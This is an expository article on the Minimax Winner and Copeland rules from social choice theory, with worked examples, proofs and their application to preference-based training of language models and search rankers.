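# The Minimax Winner and the Copeland winner: two ways to choose from pairwise preferences

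## What is being aggregated, and why may no response beat all the others?

The Minimax Winner and the Copeland winner come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. People compare options two at a time. The choice is easy if one option beats every other, but sometimes none does, and then the outcome depends on the rule. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. The Minimax Winner is a lottery over options that, on average, at least ties with any opponent. Researchers have applied both rules to search engines. They have also applied the Minimax Winner to learning agents and to language models, which developers train partly on people's comparisons between pairs of responses.

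Suppose someone asks a language model to explain a tax form, and there are three candidate responses, a, b and c. Raters see the responses two at a time and pick the one they prefer from each pair. They aren't asked for scores because people find it easier to compare two things than to score one.

### From win probabilities to margins

For each pair, the raters' choices come down to one number, the probability that a rater drawn at random picks x over y. The preference function P stretches that probability onto a scale from −1 to 1:

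P(x,y) = 2 × Pr(x preferred to y) − 1

The margin of x over y, written P(x,y), is the share of raters who pick x minus the share who pick y. If 75% pick x and 25% pick y, the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is the same as 2 × 0.75 − 1. Adding 1 to the margin and halving the result gives back the share who pick x, (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Option x beats y when the margin is positive and ties with y when it is zero.

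Since every rater who does not pick x picks y, P(y,x) = −P(x,y). A response compared with itself is an even match, so P(x,x) = 0. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) defines the same function as the expected score of a comparison, which is +1 if the first option wins and −1 if it loses. Other papers keep the raw probability and count anything above 0.5 as a win. Both scales hold the same information, but centring on zero makes the algebra shorter.

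### Three consistent raters and a cycle

Suppose the first of three raters ranks the responses abc, the second bca and the third cab. The first and third put a above b, the first and second put b above c, and the second and third put c above a. In each pair, the preferred response wins with probability 2/3, so its margin is 1/3. Each cell below gives the margin of the row's response over the column's.

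| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Every rater here is consistent, so anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. But the group as a whole prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. This is a standard example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates the same population, with options labelled R, G and B, to compare training methods.

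If three raters each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows this by splitting a long list of randomly ranked responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a fixed chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the list grows. Real people don't rank at random, so these results show only what is mathematically possible.

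No set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The scores would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), but the first two imply r(a) > r(c). Giving all three responses the same score avoids the contradiction, but it predicts a tie for every pair, when in fact the raters favored one response two to one in each. The usual way of training language models has this problem because it fits a reward model that gives each response a single score. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, a single score forces a ranking on the responses whether or not the group has one.

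A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. The three responses above have none, since each loses to one of the others. A cycle among lower-ranked responses does not rule out a Condorcet winner. If we add a response d that all three raters put first, d beats a, b and c by the full margin of 1, while a, b and c still form a cycle. So if there are no ties, every set of responses without a Condorcet winner contains a cycle, but some sets with a winner contain one too. Most published measurements count cycles.

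### Choosing at random

With no Condorcet winner, any single response leaves itself open to a rival that a majority prefers. One way out is to stop insisting on a single response. A lottery w gives each option x a probability w(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. The options with a probability above zero form its support. Against a fixed opponent y, the lottery's expected margin is the average of its options' margins, weighted by their probabilities:

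P(w,y) = Σ w(x) P(x,y), summed over all options x

A lottery that picks a or b with probability 1/2 each has an expected margin of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6 against b. It ties with c, because the margins of a and b against c cancel. Its expected margin against a is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = −1/6, so a system that always sent a would win 7 comparisons in 12 against it. A lottery that picks each of the three responses with probability 1/3 ties with a, b and c, because every column of the table adds up to zero, and this makes it a Minimax Winner.

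### Disagreement between people, inconsistency within one

A win probability of 2/3 for *a* can mean that two thirds of the raters always pick *a*, or that every rater picks *a* two times out of three. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) appeal to both possibilities in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They cite psychological evidence that individuals choose intransitively and partly at random, and add that even the combined preferences of consistent individuals are unlikely to be consistent.

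A single chooser's inconsistent choices can come from several consistent rankings. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which an individual (a person, an animal or a language model) holds several such rankings and draws one at random when it has to choose. A single rater who drew abc, bca and cab equally often would produce exactly the table above. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's apparent inconsistency may come from pooling choices made under several coherent rankings, and offers a statistical model for recovering those rankings from the pooled choices.

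Distinguishing these cases requires rater identities and repeated questions, because P does not record who chose what. The difference matters because a system that always sends x disappoints the same people every time if half the raters always prefer x and half always prefer y, but nobody in particular loses out if every rater wavers between the two.

A cycle with large enough margins is a partial exception. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". In a population of consistent rankers, the three win probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, and the three margins to at most 1. The three-rater cycle reaches these limits exactly. If a survey found a cycle with margins of 0.5 all the way round, no mixture of consistent rankings could explain it, whether the rankings varied between people or within one person. Below the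 limits, P cannot rule out such a mixture.

### How often is a Condorcet winner missing?

Dudík and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 136 search rankers from MSLR, a Microsoft dataset of search queries and documents that experts have labelled for relevance. Each ranker sorts documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. To compare two rankers, they interleaved the results into one list and used a simulated user's clicks to decide the winner. The user was "informational", meaning someone reading up on a broad topic. They thought this was more realistic than the idealised user in an earlier experiment, who examined every document. They then drew random subsets of the rankers and checked whether each had a Condorcet winner, a ranker that beats all the others. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets got larger.

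*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports the same steep fall and describes the design more fully. The researchers ran 400,000 interleaved comparisons for each pair, enough that noise should reverse only very close contests, and drew 10,000 random subsets of each size. The full set of 136 rankers lacks a Condorcet winner only under the informational model of clicking and has one under the other two standard models, so whether a winner exists depends on how users are assumed to behave. Because the full set has no winner under the informational model, the curve had to end at zero. The simulation is a good reason not to take a Condorcet winner for granted when there are many options, but it does not show how often one is missing among a handful of responses to a prompt.

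A more recent study, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that case, though it uses images. Two panels of five professional designers compared the output of four image generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. A panel's majority preferences contained a cycle on 5 to 12 of the 80 prompts (6.2% to 15.0%), depending on the criterion. Overall preference had one of the highest rates, at 15.0% in both panels. Five raters ranking four images at random would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also cut three older datasets down to five raters and four items, and found cycles in 6.0% of cases for photo-style images, 10.7% for sushi and 14.6% for films.

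These rates are upper bounds on how often there was no Condorcet winner, because in some cases with a cycle, one option will still have beaten all the others. The panels were also small, and 46.6% of all pairs split three to two. Replacing one designer could have reversed the result for any of those pairs, so some of the cycles may be due to who happened to be on the panel.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that rival factions would push the rate above 21.1%, and that since no criterion exceeds it, the designers must share a weak common taste with individual noise. That looks too strong, because two factions with fixed rankings never produce a cycle (the larger one wins every pair), and only four of the nine rates are significantly below the random one. The data show no inconsistency within a single designer, but they could hardly have shown any, because each designer kept comparing images until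 the ranking had settled.

For text, the recent figures come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but its test for cycles uses the judgements of three models. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. The rate seems to depend a lot on how the model is asked. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o's rate was 2.0% when it graded each pair on a five-point scale and the mean of its judgement distribution was taken as the verdict.

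To investigate where the cycles come from, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge compare responses from sets of three language models to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and the results were averaged. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 3.98% and 8.45% of instructions gave an intransitive result, and the highest figure came from three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.87% to 22.86%. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, explained some of the intransitivity but not all of it.

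None of these judges is a current model. A cycle in one judge's verdicts means that judge is inconsistent, which is weak evidence of how often a large population's combined preferences would form a cycle over the same texts. The 2025 and 2026 studies here don't measure how often that happens.

The rate also depends on what the options are. An option can be a single response or a policy, which is a rule that produces a response to every prompt. The margin between two policies is an average over prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. A few cycles appeared when they made only one call per comparison and assigned the positions at random.

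## What is the Minimax Winner, and why does one always exist?

In the three-rater cycle, a lottery that gave each response a probability of 1/3 tied with every response. Those probabilities were easy to guess because the three margins were equal. The right probabilities are harder to find when the margins are unequal, but every finite set of options has a lottery that no opponent beats on average. The proof and the usual definition both come from game theory.

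### The lottery with the best worst case

Suppose a developer commits to a lottery w, and a rival who knows w chooses a lottery u in reply. Each side draws one option, independently of the other, and a random rater picks the one they prefer. The developer's expected margin is the average over both draws:

P(w,u) = Σ w(x) u(y) P(x,y), summed over all pairs of options x and y

The rival will choose the u that makes this number smallest. A Minimax Winner is a lottery for which that smallest number is as large as possible, so it solves

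max over w of (min over u of P(w,u))

We only need to check w against each single option, even though there are infinitely many rival lotteries. P(w,u) is an average of the margins P(w,y), weighted by the probabilities u(y), and an average is never lower than the smallest number in it. So no lottery does better against w than the best single option does.

The best possible worst case turns out to be exactly zero, as the next few paragraphs prove. That gives a simple test. A lottery w is a Minimax Winner if

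P(w,y) ≥ 0 for every option y

Dudík and colleagues use this test as their definition, while *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) requires P(w,u) ≥ 0 for every lottery u. The two conditions are equivalent by the averaging argument. The test needs only the margins that involve an option w can draw, so a developer can check a lottery over three responses against hundreds of others without comparing those others with each other.

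An expected margin of zero means winning half of the comparisons, averaged over draws, provided the rival doesn't see the draw. A rival who saw that the developer had drawn a in the three-rater cycle could answer with c and win two times out of three.

### Why the best worst case is zero

It can't be more than zero, because the rival can always copy w. When both sides use the same lottery, the pairs (x,y) and (y,x) are equally likely and their margins cancel, so P(w,w) = 0.

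The harder part is to show that some lottery reaches zero. Treat the margins as payoffs in a game between two players, where one receives P(x,y) and the other receives −P(x,y). Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, since whatever one player gains the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every finite game of this kind

max over w of (min over u of P(w,u)) = min over u of (max over w of P(w,u))

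On the left side of the equation, the first player reveals a lottery and the second replies to it. On the right, the second player goes first. If the players could only choose single options, the order would matter. In the three-rater cycle, whoever went first would lose by 1/3, so the left side would be −1/3 and the right side 1/3. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal when the players can randomise, so a player with the right lottery loses nothing by announcing it.

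The rest of the proof uses P(x,y) = −P(y,x), which carries over from options to lotteries, so that P(w,u) = −P(u,w). Write v for the left-hand side of von Neumann's equation. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, shows in a few steps that v equals its own negative:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| v = max over w of (min over u of P(w,u)) | Definition of v |
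| = min over u of (max over w of P(w,u)) | Minimax theorem |
| = min over u of (max over w of −P(u,w)) | P(w,u) = −P(u,w) |
| = −max over u of (min over w of P(u,w)) | Moving a minus sign outside turns a maximum into a minimum and a minimum into a maximum |
| = −v | This is the first line with the letters w and u swapped |

Only zero equals its own negative, so v = 0. The lottery that attains the maximum has a worst case of zero, so it passes the test against every option.

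A Nash equilibrium is a pair of lotteries, one for each player, from which neither player gains by switching. Swamy and colleagues define the Minimax Winner as such a pair and prove that both players can use the same lottery, so a single lottery is enough to describe the solution.

The proof doesn't require preferences to be transitive or to come from a score, but it does require some limit on the options. Suppose raters always prefer the longer of two responses, and responses can be of any length. A rival can answer any lottery the developer picks with a response so long that the lottery almost never draws a longer one, so there is no Minimax Winner. Capping the length makes the set of responses finite, which guarantees a Minimax Winner. Swamy and colleagues allow infinitely many policies, so they assume that the set of policies is convex and compact (roughly, bounded and containing its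 own mixtures and limits) and use a more general minimax theorem published by Maurice Sion in 1958.

### Solving a cycle of three

Suppose a beats b by α, b beats c by β and c beats a by γ, with all three margins above zero. If the lottery draws a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, its expected margins are:

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| a | γr − αq |
| b | αp − βr |
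| c | βq − γp |

For a Minimax Winner, all three must be zero or more, so none of the probabilities can be zero. If r were zero, for example, the first line would force q to be zero and the third would then force p to be zero, but the probabilities have to add up to 1.

In fact all three margins must be exactly zero. Their average, weighted by p, q and r, is P(w,w), which is zero, and an average of numbers that are never negative can only be zero if each of them is. So αq = γr, αp = βr and βq = γp, which gives

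p : q : r = β : γ : α

Dividing each number by α + β + γ gives the probabilities, so each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If a's lead over b grows, the lottery draws c more often and a less often, because a is then a stronger reply to any lottery that sometimes draws b, and c is the option that beats a.

Brandt works through an example in which a always beats b, b beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats a with probability 5/6. The margins are α = 1, β = 1/3 and γ = 2/3, which add up to 2, so the probabilities of a, b and c are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The lottery ties with each option:

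- Against a: 1/3 × (−1) + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0
- Against b: 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = 0
- Against c: 1/6 × (−2/3) + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0

A population of consistent rankers can't produce these margins, because its margins would add up to at most 1 around a cycle, but the lottery still exists. Swamy and colleagues give another example, with margins of 2/5, 1 and 1. The formula assigns probability 5/12 to each of a and b and 1/6 to c, which matches their answer.

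With more options there is no formula this short, but standard linear programming software finds a Minimax Winner quickly. With any number of options, a Minimax Winner ties with every option in its support, because P(w,w) = 0 is a weighted average of its margins against those options, and none of those margins is negative. So an option that loses to all the others gets a probability of zero, because a lottery that mixed it with anything else would beat it, not tie with it, and a lottery that always drew it would lose to every other option. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, because any lottery that sometimes drew another option would lose to it on average.

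### When is there more than one?

A tournament, where only the direction of each result counts and there are no ties, always has exactly one Minimax Winner. Brandt credits the proof to David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan (1992) and, independently, to Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in *The Bipartisan Set of a Tournament Game* (1993). Brandl and colleagues add that the Minimax Winner is also unique when the number of voters is odd and each voter strictly ranks the options.

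The same argument about odd and even numbers covers both cases, because every margin is odd. With an odd number of voters, each margin is an odd number of votes. For example, five voters can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives margins of 5, 3 or 1. In a tournament, every margin is 1 or −1.

Now suppose there were two different Minimax Winners, w and w′. Neither beats the other, so they tie, and each must also tie with every option in the other's support. The differences d(x) = w(x) − w′(x) therefore satisfy

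Σ d(x) P(x,y) = 0, summed over all options x

for every option y in either support. They also add up to zero, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. These equations have whole-number coefficients, so if they have any solution other than all zeros, they have one in whole numbers. Halve that solution until at least one of the numbers is odd.

Every margin P(x,y) is odd except P(y,y), which is zero. Multiplying a whole number by an odd number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the sum above is even exactly when the total of all the differences except d(y) is even. All the differences add up to zero, so that total is −d(y). The sum above is zero, so d(y) must be even. This holds for every y, so none of the differences is odd, which contradicts the previous step. Therefore, there can't be two different Minimax Winners.

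There can be more than one Minimax Winner when the number of voters is even. In the simplest case, half the voters prefer a and half prefer b. The margin is zero, and Brandl and colleagues point out that every lottery over the two options is then a Minimax Winner. These lotteries include choosing each option half the time and choosing a every time. If one more voter prefers a, choosing a every time becomes the only Minimax Winner.

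There can also be several Minimax Winners when no pair is tied. Take four options with these margins of row over column:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| b | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Options a, b and d form a cycle, and the formula gives them probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. This lottery also ties with c. Options a, c and d form another cycle, with probabilities of 2/5, 4/15 and 1/3, and that lottery also ties with b. Both lotteries are Minimax Winners, and so is any mixture of them.

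The coincidence depends on a's margin over b being exactly 0.6. If half a percent of the raters switch from b to a, the margin rises to 0.61 and the only Minimax Winner is a lottery over a, c and d. If the margin falls to 0.59, the only one is a lottery over a, b and d. Brandt shows that, in general, tables with more than one Minimax Winner have measure zero, so margins drawn from a continuous distribution would almost never produce such a table. Real margins come from counting a limited number of raters, so exact ties do occur in small panels of even size. The example also shows that a small measurement error can change even a unique lottery a lot.

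### From responses to policies

A language model answers many prompts, so a developer usually wants to compare policies instead of single responses. Dudík and colleagues do this for a search engine that receives some information about the user before it chooses a ranking. The margin between two policies is an average over prompts, so swapping the policies reverses its sign, as it does for single responses. The proof therefore applies with policies as the options, and some lottery over policies at least ties with every policy in the set. When they have to learn the margins from data, Dudík and colleagues settle for an approximate winner, whose worst margin is at least −ε for some small ε. Such a lottery wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the comparisons against any policy in the set.

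This guarantee holds only on average over prompts, and only against policies in the set. Suppose a developer's set contains just a terse policy and a detailed one. Raters prefer the terse policy by 0.6 on factual questions and the detailed policy by 0.4 on requests for essays. The two kinds of prompt are equally common. The terse policy wins overall by 0.1, so the Minimax Winner always uses it and loses by 0.4 on essays. A third policy that was terse on factual questions and detailed on essays would beat both. If the set contained every possible policy, the developer could find a Minimax Winner for each prompt separately and combine them into a policy that would at least tie with any other on every prompt.

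A lottery over policies sounds as if the developer would have to store several models and pick one at random for each prompt. Often a single randomised policy can do the same job. For each prompt, its probability of giving response y is

Σ w(π) × Pr(π gives y), summed over all policies π

Suppose the lottery uses policy A with probability 2/3 and policy B with probability 1/3. On the tax-form prompt, A always sends a, while B sends a or b with equal probability. The merged policy sends a with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and b with probability 1/6. A rater who sees one response to the prompt can't distinguish the merged policy from the lottery, so all the margins stay the same.

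Swamy and colleagues use this merging to avoid storing a lottery over policies. It works only if the merged policy belongs to the set of policies under consideration, which is one reason they assume the set is convex. A set of ordinary decision trees, an example Dudík and colleagues mention, isn't convex, because each tree always gives the same answer to the same input. A neural network of fixed size may not be able to reproduce a mixture exactly either.

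In tasks with several steps, a single policy may have to take earlier actions into account to match a lottery over policies. Suppose a robot passes the same junction twice, and a lottery picks with equal probability between a policy that always turns left and one that always turns right. The robot then turns the same way both times. A single policy that tossed a fresh coin at each pass would sometimes turn left and then right, so to match the lottery it has to base the second turn on the first. Swamy and colleagues introduce policies as functions of the current state alone, but the convergence proof for their algorithm uses policies that depend on the whole history. This is less of a concern for a language model, which chooses each word based on all the words before it.

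### One idea under many names

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a randomised Condorcet winner in 1965. Peter Fishburn reached the same idea independently and studied it in more detail. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) describes a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and gives axioms to justify it. Economists still use Fishburn's term for it, "maximal lottery".

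Early versions of the rule used the majority margins in different ways. According to Brandl and colleagues, Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, while Fishburn allowed any odd function of the margins, meaning one that changes sign when the margin does. The choice changes the probabilities in Brandt's example, where the margins give a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Directions alone would give each option 1/3, and the cubes of the margins would give 1/36, 2/9 and 3/4.

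Laffond and colleagues also used directions alone. In the game their abstract describes, reproduced in Electowiki's *Bipartisan set*, two players each choose an option, and a player wins if their option beats the other's. The options that the players use in equilibrium form the bipartisan set, a name Roger Myerson suggested. Electowiki adds that one can find this set from the table of margins, but the margins can give a different set. In the four-option example, directions alone give a, b and d a probability of 1/3 each. When a's margin over b is 0.61, using the margins puts c in the support and leaves b out. Researchers call the support of a lottery based on margins the essential set.

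Researchers in other fields rediscovered the lottery and gave it new names. Brandt lists "game theory procedure" and "game theory method" from work on voting, and "Nash averaging" from work on ranking game-playing programs. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a system improves by choosing pairs of options to compare, and called it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues introduced it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns behaviour from people's comparisons, and showed that an agent can learn it by playing against itself. They chose the name Minimax Winner because, they say, it has older roots in social choice theory.

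### The other minimax rule

The name invites confusion with a voting rule that social choice theorists also call minimax, or the Simpson–Kramer rule. That rule looks up each option's worst margin and picks the single option whose worst margin is the least bad:

max over x of (min over y of P(x,y))

The Simpson–Kramer rule uses the same formula as the Minimax Winner, except that x has to be a single option. In Brandt's example, a's worst margin is −2/3, b's is −1 and c's is −1/3, so the rule picks c. The Minimax Winner also gives c the highest probability, but that probability is only 1/2. A rival who knew that the developer always sent c could reply with b and win two comparisons out of three.

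The Simpson–Kramer rule and the Minimax Winner can disagree completely. If a response d joins the three-rater cycle and loses to each of a, b and c by 0.1, its worst margin is −0.1, compared with −1/3 for each of the others. The Simpson–Kramer rule therefore picks d, the only response that loses to all the others, while the Minimax Winner never draws it.

Swamy and colleagues cite Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1973), alongside Kreweras and Fishburn, when they define the Minimax Winner. Simpson and Kramer are the usual references for the single-option rule, so they seem to be cited because that rule is also called "minimax". This doesn't affect the paper's results, because the formula in its definition maximises over lotteries.

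## What is the Copeland winner, and do its published formulas agree?

Like the Simpson–Kramer rule, the Copeland rule picks a single option, but it ignores the margin of each win. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats, whether by one vote or unanimously. The Copeland winner is the option with the highest score.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) credits the rule to Ramon Llull, a philosopher from Majorca, in 1275 and to the American mathematician Arthur Copeland, who came up with it independently in 1951. The rule resembles a sports league in which every team plays every other and the table counts results but not goals.

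Any finite set of options has a highest score, so there is always at least one Copeland winner and no need to randomise. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner, because it beats every other option and so leaves each of them with at least one loss.

Zoghi and colleagues also use the score to measure what a search engine loses while learning which ranker is best. They divide each ranker's score by its number of opponents, which gives the share of opponents it beats. The loss from comparing two rankers is the sum of their shortfalls from the best share. Suppose the best of five rankers beats three of its four opponents. Comparing a ranker that beats two with a ranker that beats one gives a loss of (3/4 − 2/4) + (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.75. Comparing the best ranker with itself gives a loss of zero.

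### How much is a tie worth?

The definition doesn't specify how to score ties. Dudík and colleagues list three sensible scores: wins, wins plus ties, and wins minus losses. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) treats wins minus losses and wins alone as separate Copeland rules, and gives an example in which they disagree. In that example, option b beats a and c, c beats a and d, a beats d, and b ties with d.

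| | Wins | Wins and ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Counting wins makes b and c joint winners, even though b beats c and never loses. Under the other two scores, b wins alone. Always choosing b is also a Minimax Winner, since no option beats b.

Another common formula gives half a point for a tie, as chess tournaments do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), which uses the rule to combine rankings, defines the score this way. It always puts the options in the same order as wins minus losses. With n options, each has n − 1 opponents, so

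wins − losses = 2 × (wins + ½ × ties) − (n − 1)

For option b, this is 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2.

Counting ties as full wins, as Llull did, can give a different order from both. This rule chooses the option with the fewest losses, so an option that ties with every other option gets the highest possible score without winning any comparisons.

If no pair is tied, all these scores agree. Zoghi and colleagues assume there are no ties for most of their results, arguing that two complex, highly engineered search rankers are unlikely to be exactly equal. The assumption is less safe for small panels of raters. If ten raters choose at random between two equally good responses, they will split five to five 24.6% of the time.

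### Why there are often several Copeland winners

Even without tied pairs, two or more options can share the top score. If there is no Condorcet winner, this always happens with three or four options. With three, each option wins once, so all three tie. With four, there are six comparisons and therefore six wins in total. No option wins all three of its comparisons, so the top score is 2. If only one option had two wins, the other three would have at most one each, making at most five wins in total, so at least two options must share the top score. A sole Copeland winner that isn't a Condorcet winner therefore needs at least five options, with scores such as 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

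Adding more raters doesn't help if the direction of each result stays the same.

Swamy and colleagues introduce the Copeland winner with an example of four options whose margins are all −1, 0 or 1. They report that a beats c, c beats d and d beats a, and that a and d have the largest row sums (the totals of their margins). They also report that the Minimax Winner draws a, c and d with probability 1/3 each.

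These facts determine almost all the other results. Each of a, c and d wins once and loses once within the cycle, so its row sum equals its margin over b. Since a and d share the largest sum, they must do equally well against b, and better than c does. If a and d only tied with b, c would lose to b, and so would a lottery over a, c and d. A Minimax Winner can't lose to b, so a and d must both beat b, while c either ties with b or loses to it.

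| | a | b | c | d | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 or 1 |
| c | −1 | 0 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The Copeland winners are a and d, with two wins each. If c ties with b and ties count as wins, c is also a Copeland winner.

Choosing between a and d requires a tie-break. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* breaks ties by Borda score, which depends on the sum of an option's margins, but a and d have the same sum. Their head-to-head result would favour d. However, every rater prefers c to d, giving c the full margin of 1, even though c has only one win. Picking a is no better, because every rater prefers d to a.

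In Swamy and colleagues' example, a and d have equal Copeland scores even though d beats a with probability 1. They say that breaking the tie could leave half the population unsatisfied, but they illustrate this with raters who split evenly between a and d, which is a different population. Their example supports a stronger objection to choosing a single option, because every option has a rival that everyone prefers. It requires unusual raters, though, since the margins around the cycle add up to 3, well above the limit of 1 for raters with consistent rankings.

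### Counting wins or summing margins

Swamy and colleagues first describe the Copeland winner in words, as the option that beats the largest number of others. Their formula for it, however, picks the option x with the largest value of

Σ P(x,y), summed over all options y

In the four-option example, the formula and the description agree. Each win adds 1 to the sum, each loss subtracts 1 and each tie adds nothing, so the sum is the number of wins minus the number of losses. But when the margins vary, a big win adds more than a small one, so the sum no longer just counts wins and losses.

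Suppose 20 raters rank three responses. Eleven rank them xyz, seven yzx and two zyx. Response x beats both y and z by 11 to 9, a margin of 0.1, while y beats z by 18 to 2, a margin of 0.8.

| | x | y | z | Wins | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| y | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| z | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

Response x wins both its comparisons, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only Copeland winner. The Minimax Winner puts all its probability on x. But y has the largest sum, because its big win over z outweighs its narrow loss to x.

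The option with the largest sum of margins is the Borda winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Dudík and colleagues define it as the option most likely to beat an opponent drawn uniformly at random, and they distinguish it from the Copeland winner. Against an opponent drawn this way from the other two responses, y wins 67.5% of the time and x wins 55%. When raters give full rankings, awarding two points for first place and one for second produces the same order, with 27 points for y, 22 for x and 11 for z.

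A developer who wants a response that few people dislike might well prefer y, because nine of the 20 raters put x last and nobody puts y last. The case for x is that most raters prefer it to either alternative. The sum also depends on z, a response that hardly anyone wants. If the developer drops z, x beats y on every rule, even though no rater has changed their mind about x and y.

Another weakness of counting wins is that the score jumps when a margin crosses zero. If two of the raters who ranked the responses xyz switched to yxz, y would beat x by 11 to 9 and become the Copeland winner. The sums would change much less, with x's falling from 0.2 to 0 and y's rising from 0.7 to 0.9. The Minimax Winner would also switch from x to y, so the lottery doesn't avoid this problem.

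### What does a sum over infinitely many policies mean?

Swamy and colleagues write their formula for policies rather than responses, and sum over every policy in their convex set. If the set contains at least two policies, it also contains all their mixtures, so it is infinite. The sum has no definite value without a choice of how much weight to give each policy.

The choice of weights can change the winner. Take a single prompt with the responses x, y and z above, and let the policies be all the ways of randomising over them. Once the policies have weights that add up to 1, we can replace the whole collection of opponents with a single average opponent, which sends x, y and z with probabilities p, q and r. The expected margins against it are:

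- Always sending x: 0.1q + 0.1r
- Always sending y: 0.8r − 0.1p

Since p, q and r add up to 1, y does better when r is above 1/8 and x does better when r is below 1/8. Always sending z never does better than always sending x, and a mixture can't do better than the best response in it. So the formula picks y if the weighting makes z a fairly common opponent, and x if z is rare. The raters' preferences don't determine which weighting is right.

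It isn't clear what equal weights would be for a neural network, though they seem like the obvious default. Spreading the weight evenly over the network's parameters would generally give a different average opponent from spreading it evenly over its possible behaviours. Even in a finite list of policies, entering the same one twice doubles its weight.

Counting wins has the same difficulty. In an infinite set, a policy can beat infinitely many others, so the count has to be replaced by the share of policies it beats, which also requires a weighting. The Minimax Winner doesn't need one because it is defined by performance against the worst-case opponent rather than an average over opponents.

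### Which claims hold under which formula?

Some of Swamy and colleagues' claims about the Copeland winner depend on whether the winner comes from a count or a sum. Their complaint that it is often not unique fits the count. With graded margins, the Borda winner is non-unique only if the two highest sums are exactly equal, and a small change in the raters' choices would usually break the tie. But their remark that training a reward model is "akin to computing Copeland Winners" fits the sum better, because fitted rewards are closely linked to Borda scores.

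They also claim that the Minimax Winner is "a strict generalization" of the Copeland winner. They reason that if some reward function explains the preferences, the Minimax Winner is the best policy under that reward. Whether a sum of margins also picks that policy depends on what "explains" means.

If rewards only have to predict which response wins each pair, then rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit the preferences over x, y and z. The Minimax Winner is x, which also has the highest count, but y has the largest sum. Reward models usually make the stronger assumption that the margin between two responses grows with the difference in their rewards. Under that assumption, the response with the highest reward does better than any other response against every shared opponent, so it also has the largest sum. The example violates this assumption because x beats y and so would have to beat z by more than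 y's margin of 0.8, but it beats z by only 0.1.

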